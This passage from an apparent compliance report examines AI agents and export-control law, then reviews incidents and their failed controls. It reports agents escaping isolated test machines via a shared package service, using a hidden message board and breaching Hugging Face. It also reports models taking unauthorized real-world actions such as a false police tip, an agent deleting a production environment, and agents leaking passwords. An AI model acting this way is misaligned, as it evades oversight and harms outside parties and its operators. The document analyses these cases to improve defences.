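3. The agent finds the cause and posts a summary in the channel, with the size and spacing of the blade's cooling holes.
4. The Indian colleague reads it. The company has now probably made a deemed export to India without a license.

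Whether export controls apply to an agent's summary of a controlled drawing depends on what the summary contains. "The blade analysis is finished" reveals no controlled technology, but the dimensions of the cooling holes probably do. "The cracks start at the cooling holes" is harder to classify, and an export specialist should decide. Until then, the summary should keep the drawing's restrictions, just as it would keep a compartment label.

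If the colleague hasn't seen the message, the company may still be able to delete it in time. But phones often display new messages automatically, and if the colleague works in Bangalore, the summary leaves the country as soon as the agent posts it.

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) require authorization for "any act causing the release" of technology, with no exception for acts by software. Lack of intent isn't much of a defense, because the government can generally impose civil penalties without proving intent.

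Mixed channels are common even when few employees lack authorization. If 5% of staff lack it and channel membership is random, a 12-person channel has a 46% chance of including at least one of them. As with other restricted files, the agent should post only what everyone in the channel may read. The company could also apply for a license for the Indian engineer, which would let the team work together normally.

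The EAR can also apply to design work done abroad. If a foreign office's agent mixes controlled US technology with local work, the result may be exempt if the US share is small enough, usually up to 25% of the value, or 10% for the most restricted countries. The office must first file a report to use this exemption. But for some turbine technology, no US share is small enough to be exempt, and the rules apply even if someone abroad only consults it. An agent that searches the whole company's files could bring a foreign project under US rules without its engineers noticing.

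### Does encryption solve the problem?

Under both regimes, sending or storing encrypted data is not an export if it meets certain conditions. Commerce introduced its version in 2016. The State Department followed with a rule in the Federal Register (2019), which covers properly encrypted data that passes through or is stored on foreign infrastructure. The current ITAR version is in the eCFR's *Activities that are not exports, reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports*.

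| Condition | EAR, section 734.18 | ITAR, section 120.54 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of data | Unclassified | Unclassified |
| Method | End-to-end encryption | End-to-end encryption |
| Strength | The federal standard FIPS 140-2 or its successor, or something equally effective | The same standard, or protection at least comparable to 128-bit AES |
| Location | Not intentionally stored in a country under a US arms embargo | Not intentionally stored in a proscribed country or sent to someone there, and not sent from one |
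| Recipient | The intended recipient, though giving a foreign person the key may require a license | The sender, a US person in the United States, or someone with authorization |

To count as end-to-end encrypted here, data must stay encrypted from the sender, or the edge of the sender's secure in-country network, to the intended recipient or the edge of theirs. Nobody may give a third party the means to decrypt it. Ryan Heidorn, a compliance specialist quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Exporters Should Be Very Careful of Misusing New End-to-End Encryption Carveout* (2020), warned that this is "probably more difficult than you'd think."

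If the provider counts as a third party, a hosted model normally fails this test because the provider's servers must decrypt a drawing before the model can process it. Encrypting the connection doesn't help, because the provider holds the key at the other end.

The firm could argue that the provider is the intended recipient. That seems a fair reading of the text, but it helps the firm little. The exclusion would then cover the drawing only in transit to the provider, and under ITAR the recipient would have to be a US person in the United States or have authorization. A provider that meets this test with US servers and staff barely needs the exclusion, because transfers between US persons inside the country aren't exports. If the provider has foreign servers or staff, the firm would still need authorization for what happens after decryption.

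This argument is based on the wording of the rules. Neither agency seems to have published a decision applying the exclusion to hosted models, so a firm with a lot at stake should ask the relevant agency before relying on any interpretation of it.

The exclusion is more useful for storage. A firm could keep encrypted backups of its agents' logs on a foreign server, as long as only the firm holds the keys. A search index the provider can read wouldn't qualify. For controlled designs, the simplest choices are a model the firm runs itself or a provider that promises US servers and US-person staff in its contract, alongside the usual confidentiality terms.

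### When the wrong people had access

Companies can face penalties when their own systems give unauthorized employees access to controlled data. In February 2024, Boeing agreed to pay $51 million to settle 199 alleged ITAR violations. According to the State Department, three employees in China downloaded technical data 25 times between 2013 and 2017, including data on fighter jets. Boeing disclosed the violations itself, and most dated from before 2020. The department suspended $24 million of the penalty on condition that Boeing spend it on compliance, and required an outside compliance officer and external audits.

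The downloads in China needed no hacking or theft. An agent that searched under a shared account would make this kind of failure worse. The server couldn't detect that the person asking was in China, and 25 downloads could take a few seconds.

Microsoft's "digital escorts" are a warning that human supervisors may not understand the work they supervise. In July 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the US Defense Department. Because these engineers weren't allowed direct access, US staff with security clearances, known as escorts, entered commands for them. Many escorts lacked the technical skill to tell whether a command was safe. Within days, Microsoft said it would stop using engineers in China for the department's systems.

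That dispute concerned the Pentagon's cloud rules, not an export-control penalty, but the same weakness can affect agents. An engineer who approves an agent's commands without understanding them is in much the same position as an escort. Having a US citizen in the loop satisfies a rule about who enters or approves commands, but it protects the data only if that person can recognize a bad one. The case also shows why a firm should ask providers who maintains their systems and from where.

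### Turning a technology control plan into permissions

Companies usually manage these duties through a technology control plan, a document that states which items are controlled, who may see them and how the company prevents anyone else from seeing them. Friling Law lists inadequate plans as a common source of legal exposure.

The EAR contain an exemption for companies outside the United States that share controlled technology with employees from third countries. Under one of several options, the company must screen those employees for substantive ties to countries under a US arms embargo, have them sign confidentiality agreements and maintain a written security plan. Ties can include regular travel to such a country, business relationships there or a salary from it. The company must keep the screening records for five years or for as long as the person works there, whichever is longer.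 The exemption covers only long-term employees and certain full-time contractors, so a model provider's support staff wouldn't normally qualify.

The same plan can set an agent's permissions:

| Part of the plan | For employees | For agents |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled items | Staff mark drawings and code with their export classification | Indexes, memories and summaries keep the classification of their sources |
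| Authorized people | The firm records who may see each class of item | The server checks the requester's authorization before it issues a token |
| Barriers | Locked rooms and restricted folders | A separate sandbox, with a model whose location and staff the firm has checked |
| Sharing | Staff check who is in a meeting | Software checks every reader before the agent posts |
| Records | Screening files and visitor logs | Logs of what the agent showed to whom, and where the model ran |
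| Changes | The firm reviews access when someone changes jobs or immigration status | The firm reviews the arrangement when the provider changes its model, data center or subcontractors |

The server needs only a yes-or-no answer on whether each person is authorized, so the agent never has to see passport details. This matters because US law also restricts discrimination by citizenship. If export staff make the decision, a manager is less likely to exclude every foreign engineer when only some need a license.

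An agent could help classify old files, the most tedious job in the plan. But one wrong label on a drawing would carry over to every summary made from it, so a specialist should confirm any label that loosens a restriction.

### When Commerce treated a model as the export

Export rules can also apply to the models that run agents, which is a separate issue from the release of a firm's own drawings. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person access to its Fable and Mythos models. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate its users by nationality, so it disabled the models for everyone.

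The order reportedly followed a US company's warning that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards against cyberattacks (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic considered the problem narrow (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026).

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which notifies one company that it now needs a license for something. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that Commerce had used such letters fairly often for chip exports to China, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

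Lawyers mainly objected that using a hosted model is not a release, because the user only exchanges text with the model and never sees its source code or its weights, the numbers it learned in training. BIS had said in 2014 that using cloud software without downloading it is not an export, and that opinion was still on its website when it sent the letter. Mayer Brown also points out that one of the two legal provisions in the letter concerns military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia, while the order applied to foreigners from all countries.

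The Harvard Law Review essay suggests Commerce might argue in reply that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers, a process known as distillation. The essay counters that the EAR exempt compiled programs from the deemed-export rule, even though people can, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from them. Rozenshtein also suggests that some of a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology, for example if they help someone build a cyberweapon. He finds the order's legal basis plausible overall but thinks it "far from clear" that remote use alone is an export.

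The objectors have the better reading of the regulations, though this is an opinion. The theory about individual answers is the government's most promising argument, but the letter named the models, not particular answers.

Commerce withdrew the license requirement in stages, before the courts could settle much. On June 23, a customer with developers in Canada sued the US government (Stanciuc, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, 2026). Three days later, in a second letter, Commerce exempted selected partners and the foreign employees of both those partners and Anthropic from the requirement for Mythos 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of partners "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). On June 30, he lifted the requirement for both models (Cybersecurity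 News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026).

The government hasn't given up the power it claimed. In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler defended the order before a House committee. He said that, unlike license applications, such letters don't require review by other departments, and that AI companies now know BIS has tools to limit a model's spread (S&P Global, 2026).

The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote access to controlled items when use of those items could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The House passed it in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, and in March it was in a Senate committee. If it becomes law, BIS will still have to write rules on which items need a license. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein treat the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this authority today. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive,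 because Congress sometimes passes a law just to remove doubt.

In November BIS took a narrower approach to remote access. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes a rule meant to stop companies from using third-country data centers to get around chip export limits. The rule requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center if the supplier knows the center will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. It also removes the control-list entry for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

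The new license requirement depends on how a data center will use its chips, so it doesn't make a foreign engineer's use of a coding agent an export. The law firm Wiley concludes in its alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the rule narrows BIS's older position on remote access but doesn't entirely overturn it.

A firm cannot use these arguments about models to excuse revealing its own controlled designs. The Indian engineer who reads the blade's dimensions has seen the technology itself, whether or not using the model was also an export.

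Because of the June order, any agent that ran on Fable or Mythos stopped working for more than two weeks. A firm that handles controlled data should have a second model ready and check that model's provider, including its servers and staff, in advance. Otherwise, engineers under deadline may switch to whatever model is available and send it drawings that its provider isn't authorized to receive.

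## What have incidents and audits shown about where the controls fail?

Boeing's export violations and Microsoft's digital escorts involved people using ordinary computer systems. Since late 2025, companies have also had to explain failures involving AI agents. The best-documented cases come from technology companies and AI laboratories, and no firm is known to have lost a chip or machine design in any of them. But engineering firms also rely on the controls that failed, such as access roles, approvals, monitoring and isolated machines.

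### Bad advice that somebody followed

In March 2026, Meta employees could see company and user data without permission for almost two hours. An employee had asked a technical question on an internal forum, and an engineer asked an in-house agent to analyze it. The agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. The advice was wrong, and an employee who followed it made the data visible to colleagues. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating.

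Accounts differ on how much the agent did. The Information, which first reported the incident, using internal messages and an incident report, describes a rogue agent that caused the exposure by acting without approval. In The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), Meta's spokesperson says that the agent only answered a question and that a footer labeled the answer as coming from a bot. OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, puts the most blame on the agent.

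These accounts are compatible. The agent posted without permission, but a person made the change that exposed the data. Meta's version is more useful for finding the failed control, though Meta understates its own responsibility when it says the engineer should have known better or checked further. One employee's mistake was apparently enough to open sensitive data to many people. Requiring a second person to approve any change that widens access would have helped, whether the bad advice came from an agent, a colleague or an old manual.

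Tighter permissions for the agent might not have prevented the exposure at Meta. In ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, Nik Kairinos, who runs the AI safety company RAIDS AI, points out that the agent needed only a person who trusted its output, not privileged access.

Amazon described a similar mistake that same month. An engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, which contributed to one of several outages on the company's shopping site. Amazon called the cause "unrelated to AI," which understates the tool's role, but admitted that its systems let one team's error spread further than it should have. It has since updated its internal guidance. An engineering firm's old design notes could mislead an agent in the same way, so the firm should mark superseded documents and keep them out of the agent's search results.

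### An agent with its operator's permissions

In December 2025, Amazon Web Services customers in part of mainland China lost access to Cost Explorer, a service for tracking their spending. The Financial Times blamed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. According to GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools*, the newspaper's four sources said that engineers had let Kiro make changes and that it decided to "delete and recreate the environment," which caused a 13-hour interruption.

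Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and that any developer tool could have caused the same problem. It added that the outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customers had asked about it. Amazon also called the newspaper's report of a second outage "entirely false." A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened in a part of Amazon outside AWS, so the dispute is partly about which division it belonged to.

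Amazon and the Financial Times could both be right about the December incident, because the agent, Kiro, chose to delete the environment and its role allowed it to. Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* reports that Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes, but it had its operator's permissions, which a human error had made broader than expected. An agent that uses an employee's access also gets any permissions the employee was given by mistake.

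Amazon now requires peer review for access to production systems, the ones customers use. The production system is a better place for this check than the agent's own settings, because a rule enforced there applies to every account and tool. Amazon's argument that any tool could have done the damage is also a good reason to adopt such a rule. It can prevent a single bad decision by an agent from deleting a live system, even if the firm didn't predict that decision.

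### Warnings that didn't reach the responders

OpenAI had a more serious incident in July 2026, while it was testing its models' hacking abilities. Agents escaped their isolated machines and got into parts of the company's research network. They also broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that agents reached other outside systems. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

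The agents' machines were supposed to be isolated from each other, and many had no direct internet access. But they all got software packages from one internal service that was connected to the internet. OpenAI had checked the isolated machines, but previously unknown flaws in the shared service let agents exchange messages and reach the internet through it.

An engineering firm's internal package store could link agents in the same way, which is another reason to let them only read from it. A separate process should bring in new packages. Firms should also check shared log servers and simulation job queues, since anything that two agents can both write to and read from may connect them.

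Monitoring failed because OpenAI didn't apply it to these evaluations, even though they ran with fewer safeguards than customers' models have. The company already had software that checked its models' reasoning for signs of misbehavior, and used it on many training runs and most internal coding work. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face, though the older version might have caught less.

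OpenAI's staff also had several chances to act:

- **Late May:** An internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and noticed unauthorized internet access.
- **June:** An alert failed to stop the evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.
- **July 5:** Security staff opened an incident after agents' heavy use crashed the package service. They removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the service and let the evaluations resume.
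- **July 16:** Hugging Face announced the intrusion.
- **July 19:** An OpenAI alert about unusual use of credentials started a wider investigation, which connected the agents to Hugging Face the next day.

The leaders of the July 5 response didn't know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered, although colleagues had seen some of it about six weeks earlier. They repaired the service without learning what the agents had been doing with it. The CIA had a similar problem when its medical, personnel and security staff failed to combine what they knew about an employee.

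The type of incident also affects who hears about it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* reports that the company first treated the breach mainly as a security problem and only later understood that the models had been resorting to forbidden methods to solve hard tasks. At the pump company, a report of a crashed build server would normally go to the IT staff. Their incident form should have a field for which agents were running at the time, and the answer should go to whoever is responsible for those agents.

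OpenAI has since changed its rule for severe alerts. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June and July, by contrast, the evaluations continued while people were still unsure what was happening.

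The 30 minutes start when the teams are paged. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a separate target for the system to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning. An agent could therefore keep working for an hour after detection, long enough to copy a large repository. OpenAI plans to automate shutdowns for severe cases. Its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, so a firm that spends $500,000 a year running agents might pay about $100,000 more for similar coverage.

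The agents also had no good way to give up, which was a less obvious weakness. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), but those tasks made up 93% of the ones agents discussed on the message board during the incident. The company is now training models to stop or ask for help when a task appears impossible. Firms that use agents for debugging can accept "I couldn't reproduce the fault" as a result. This costs nothing and gives the agent less reason to look for access elsewhere.

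### Test machines that were online

Anthropic found that its models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during tests because a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access. An automated check that tried to reach an outside website before each run would have revealed the mistake.

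Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 session records found three such incidents but missed a fourth, from January 2026, because it left out some records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff discovered the gap in August, about seven months after the incident, while gathering records for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models.

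The company then searched about 481 million records. An initial scan selected 9.2 million of them, about 2%, and Claude reviewed those without finding any other cases as serious. This is reassuring about the overall scale of the problem, although a Claude model reviewing other Claude models may share some of their blind spots. The company's earlier search had failed because nobody had a complete list of the sessions with internet access.

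In nine of 43 test runs (21%) by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately left internet access on, but no longer leaves it on by default. The runs involved hacking tasks with safeguards turned off, so the 21% figure can't predict what an agent fixing a pump controller would do.

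Another Anthropic report also covers internal use, which is closer to an engineering firm's situation. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes Claude running commands on someone else's server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and getting around restrictions on data and web access. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and notified the agencies.

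In July, Claude submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable." The harm was small because the recipient's controls, rather than Anthropic's, marked the tip as spam. A firm's agent could similarly send an unfinished specification through a supplier's contact form, so forms that reach outsiders need the same restrictions as email.

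Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. It has also built a classifier that detects unexpected internet access or attempts to escape a test environment. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Automatic blocking is faster than OpenAI's 30-minute rule, but it depends on software detecting the problem. A firm could use both, with automatic blocks for clear violations and a deadline for cases that need human judgment.

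### Business software, exposed keys and recorded screens

Attackers can also use their own agents. In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral announced that its agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in less than 12 hours (see also Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the weaknesses were in outside business software that Anthropic used. Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its program for reporting security flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

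The agents reached some sales, personnel and IT records, including pay details and Slack messages. Anthropic says its monitoring detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it and that staff closed the access the same day, according to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), an automated news summary. The agents didn't reach source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. If that is right, the separation between Anthropic's business systems and its most valuable files worked. Engineering firms should check their own separation, because sales records and chat messages can contain customers' specifications even when the design repository is secure.

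A coding assistant leaked live production passwords and personnel-system keys because it could read them. Udinmwen (2026), in *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, reports that the problem recurred across ten sessions and that agents ignore past warnings. TechRadar files the story under a product from the security company NordLayer, so the finding may come from a vendor with a commercial interest. The basic weakness is familiar, though, and in Goel's small experiment, removing the secrets stopped the same kind of leak.

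Correcting an agent in one session does little for the next if the agent won't remember it. The firm has to change the environment instead, by removing passwords from the files and settings the agent can read. It should also replace any password an agent has already read, because it may now be in the model provider's records, a session log and the agent's memory.

In April 2026, Meta began recording US employees' keystrokes, mouse clicks and screens to train AI models to use software. WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* reports that, according to an internal notice in June, anyone at Meta could open some of the data. The exposure covered 45,000 database tables, which included private conversations and information about performance.

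More than 1,600 Meta employees had signed a petition in May warning of breaches and unauthorized disclosure. Meta had no indication that employees had improperly opened the data, but its technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, acknowledged that the program hadn't met the standards in its own privacy review. The standards were suitable, but Meta didn't follow them when it built the system.

Engineering firms that want to train agents on their own employees' work could repeat this exposure, although no agent caused it. A recording of a chip designer's screen contains whatever the designer opened, including files from several compartments. If the recordings go into a general training database, the access lists on the original files no longer protect that content. Each recording needs the strictest restrictions that apply to anything it shows.

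Amazon spent $1.8 million on a failed coding project that used Claude, and nobody noticed the overspending for nearly five months (Udinmwen, 2026, *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain*). That is about $12,000 a day. Spending limits also help with security, because an agent that reads far more than its task requires will usually run up a larger bill. A daily limit for each agent could catch this even if no one is monitoring its file access.

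### What surveys can and can't measure

Surveys suggest that problems with agents are common, but their figures vary widely depending on the question. For example, Pogorelec notes that the 95% figure from Trellix's survey of security chiefs counts every company that linked an AI agent or other autonomous system to any insider incident, however minor, in the previous 12 months. The figure also doesn't establish that the agent caused the incident. A case in which an employee used an agent to find a file before stealing it might count.

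The same survey attributes nearly three-quarters of insider incidents to people. Among the 587 companies that reported an incident, careless or accidental actions by people made up 43% of incidents on average, deliberate abuse 29%, and AI or autonomous systems 28%. These categories may be unreliable, because an employee's misuse of an agent could be counted under either deliberate abuse or AI.

Respondents estimated that they took about seven hours to detect an insider incident and another eight to respond. These figures can include only incidents that somebody noticed. Suppose a firm detects nine incidents after seven hours each and a tenth after 300 days. The average for all ten is about 30 days, but a survey taken before the firm discovers the tenth would give an average of seven hours. The long delays at the CIA, Google and OpenAI suggest that the missing cases would raise the detection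 estimate considerably.

ITPro gives figures from two other vendors. In SailPoint's survey, 39% of respondents said agents had accessed unauthorized systems, and 32% said agents had downloaded inappropriate data. Okta found that 78% of security leaders considered access and permissions for "non-human identities" their main security concern. Okta asked about concerns rather than incidents, so its higher figure doesn't mean that more companies had a problem.

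Trellix, SailPoint and Okta all sell products that address the risks in their surveys. The answers may still be accurate, but the companies have a reason to ask broad questions and publicize the highest numbers. Security chiefs may also overstate the problem to get a larger budget, or understate it because they are responsible for it. In the Trellix survey, 69% of respondents worried about their own liability.

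In the Trellix survey, 63% of respondents admitted that they couldn't see well enough how employees use AI tools, and 52% had no working strategy for insider risk. These may be the survey's most believable answers, because they reflect badly on the respondents. They also give another reason to distrust the headline figure, since a company that can't see how its staff use agents can't reliably count the incidents those agents cause.

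### Has anyone independently audited agents' permissions?

No one seems to have published an independent audit of what a company's agents can access, like the inspector general's audit of privileged users at the NSA. The closest is a 91-page analysis of the OpenAI incident by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. OpenAI asked them to examine only July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

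That week includes the attack on Hugging Face but not the late-May sighting, the June alert, the July 5 response or the July 19 detection. The outside researchers therefore examined how the agents behaved, while the account of the company's missed warnings comes mainly from OpenAI. The security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI check its understanding, but as an adviser. OpenAI's report is unusually frank about its mistakes, but it is still the company's own account, and auditors later contradicted progress that the NSA had reported.

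Outside review can help even before the reviewers find anything. Anthropic discovered the gap in its first search because it had to gather records for METR. A company has a reason to compile a complete list of sessions if it knows an outsider will ask for one.

An auditor could check an engineering firm's agents without access to the model. The auditor could choose agents at random, list everything each one can open or change, and compare that list with its assigned work. Revoking one agent's credentials would then show whether that agent stops, along with any agents it started. A sample of 60 agents would be enough for a useful first check. If 5% of a large number of agents had excessive access, the chance that the sample would include none of them would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%.

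A random sample of agents would be less useful for finding rare but dangerous permissions. If only one agent in 1,000 can use a signing key, a random sample of 60 has a 94% chance of missing that agent. The auditor should therefore also identify the most valuable assets and list every agent that can reach them.

### Published cases and the controls that failed

Published cases are a biased sample, so they can't show how often each control fails. AI laboratories are prominent in the record because OpenAI and Anthropic study their models' misbehavior and publish much of what they find. Several of the Meta and Amazon cases became public because employees spoke to reporters or internal documents leaked. A pump manufacturer has little reason to announce that an agent opened the wrong drawings, and reporters are less likely to ask about it.

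An outage is easy to notice because it affects customers at once, but an agent that reads a secret design may leave only a log entry. The lack of a known design theft is therefore only weak evidence that agents haven't contributed to one. Successful controls also go unreported, since a server refusing an agent's request doesn't make the news.

Incident databases can add to the distortion, because anyone who counts articles instead of events may count one disputed claim several times. For example, the AI Incident Database's file on the Kiro outage includes *How an AI Bot Named Kiro Took Down AWS Cost Explorer* (2026), a personal blog post that blames the bot's decision and "not a human engineer," although Amazon disputes this.

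| Case | Control that failed | How long the problem lasted or went unnoticed | What changed, or should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's Kiro outage, December 2025 | Limits on the operator's role, and approval before changes | 13-hour outage, according to the Financial Times | Amazon requires peer review for production access |
| Meta's exposure after bad advice, March 2026 | Approval for the agent's post, and checks on a change to access | Almost two hours | Meta carried out a security review |
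| Amazon's shopping-site outage, reported March 2026 | Accuracy of internal documents, and limits on one team's error | Amazon gave no duration | Amazon updated its guidance |
| Meta's employee-tracking data, June 2026 | Access limits on recorded data | At most about three months | Bosworth promised to share the findings |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026 | Isolation, monitoring coverage and escalation of warnings | About seven weeks from the first sighting to the wider investigation | OpenAI expanded monitoring and set a 30-minute deadline for severe alerts |
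| Anthropic's online test machines, reported July and September 2026 | Isolation, and a complete list of sessions to search | About seven months for the January incident | Anthropic built a classifier that blocks escape attempts |
| UK AI Security Institute's tests, reported August 2026 | Limits on internet access | The institute published its report on August 4 | The institute no longer turns on internet access as standard |
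| Anthropic's unintended actions, reported October 2026 | Limits on websites and forms | About two months in the police case | Anthropic suspended live internet access for internal evaluations |
| Cathedral's intrusion at Anthropic, October 2026 | Security of outside business software | Anthropic noticed some of it before Cathedral's report | Anthropic closed the access the same day |
| Coding assistant's password leak, reported November 2026 | Separation of live passwords from the agent | Ten sessions | Firms should remove and replace exposed passwords |
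| Amazon's coding bill, reported August 2026 | Oversight of spending | Nearly five months | Firms should set a spending limit for each agent |
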